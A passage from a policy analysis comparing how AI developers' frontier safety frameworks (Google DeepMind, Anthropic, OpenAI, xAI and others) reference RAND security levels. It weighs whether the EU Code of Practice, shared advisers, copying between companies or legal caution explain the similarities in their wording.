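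SaferAI's scoring may itself encourage companies to name RAND levels, since Google DeepMind earned a high mark on this criterion for doing so. SaferAI is a nonprofit, so this would not be government influence.

The Future of Life Institute compared the wording of the Code's safety and security measures with five companies' frameworks, without scoring them. It found no public framework for three other developers, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. Anthropic came closest to meeting the Code's requirement to define potential attackers, although the institute criticised its measures as high-level outcomes that were hard to act on or measure. OpenAI listed safeguards only as examples. Google DeepMind named RAND's levels but did not specify the measures for reaching them, because it expected those measures to change substantially.

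The institute's last criticism of Google DeepMind is accurate, but the company would not necessarily be breaching the final Code, because details of security measures belong mainly in the confidential Model Report.

Most of the framework versions compared were published too early for companies to respond to the Code. Anthropic and OpenAI published theirs before the final text, and Meta published its version four days after it. Only xAI and Google DeepMind published theirs more than a month after it. Differences between the frameworks and the Code therefore show where companies stood when its duties began, but are little evidence of whether the Code later changed the frameworks.

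Both assessments cover companies' documents, not their practice, so Amazon's high score does not mean that its model weights are harder to steal than Anthropic's. SaferAI warns that a company with strong security and a short framework will score worse than one that makes detailed promises and breaks them.

### Other explanations for the similarities

The people who write frameworks, advise companies and comment on regulation form a small community, and ideas can pass between them without any official text. SaferAI helped G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, write its framework and later assessed it, a connection SaferAI discloses. G42 received the highest score for the clarity of its security target, which may reflect that advice. A company and a regulator with the same advisers can end up with the same wording even if neither has read the other's text.

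Developers also copy from each other. Google DeepMind lists policies by Anthropic and OpenAI among the work that informed its framework. One idea that has spread is that a company may relax its safeguards if competitors with similar models have weaker ones. SaferAI found such clauses in Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks, which both predate the final Code, and then in version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's.

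Google DeepMind's clause is closer to those of its competitors than to the Code, although its similarity to the Code's exemption for models weaker than a downloadable one might suggest official influence. The clause lets Google DeepMind take account of any publicly available model with weaker security, including one that people can use only through its developer's servers.

More capable models are another reason to strengthen security. In its August 2025 template, METR notes that the developers of Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had decided, as a precaution, that their models might give non-experts dangerous help with biological weapons, and had added corresponding protections. The companies based these decisions on their own thresholds and tests, but made them around the time the EU finished the Code. A company that improved its security in the summer of 2025 could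 therefore easily appear to have done so because of the EU.

This explanation accounts well for when security improved, but poorly for the wording used to describe the improvements. A more capable model may be a reason to investigate insiders more thoroughly, but it doesn't explain why a framework would use the phrase "hardening interface-access to unreleased model parameters".

Legal caution could explain why so few companies name a level. SB 53 gives them a reason to be vague because it requires them to follow their own frameworks, and Signatories to the EU Code are also expected to carry out what they have written. SaferAI acknowledges that detailed commitments may expose a company to liability.

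If companies loosened their commitments to reduce legal risk, official texts did affect the use of RAND's levels, but in the opposite direction from the one the EU drafters intended. The changes from "would" to "may" in xAI's framework and the new discretion in version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework fit this explanation. Both companies published these changes within three months of the final Code. But neither is known to have given legal risk as its reason, and a company may also want more freedom because its competitors are moving fast.

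Google DeepMind's current framework uses RAND's terms cautiously, in a way that gives a regulator little to enforce. It names RAND's levels but calls them recommendations, excludes the benchmarks, says that "security level N" means only security "generally aligned" with RAND's level, and reserves the company's right to decide that something else is adequate.
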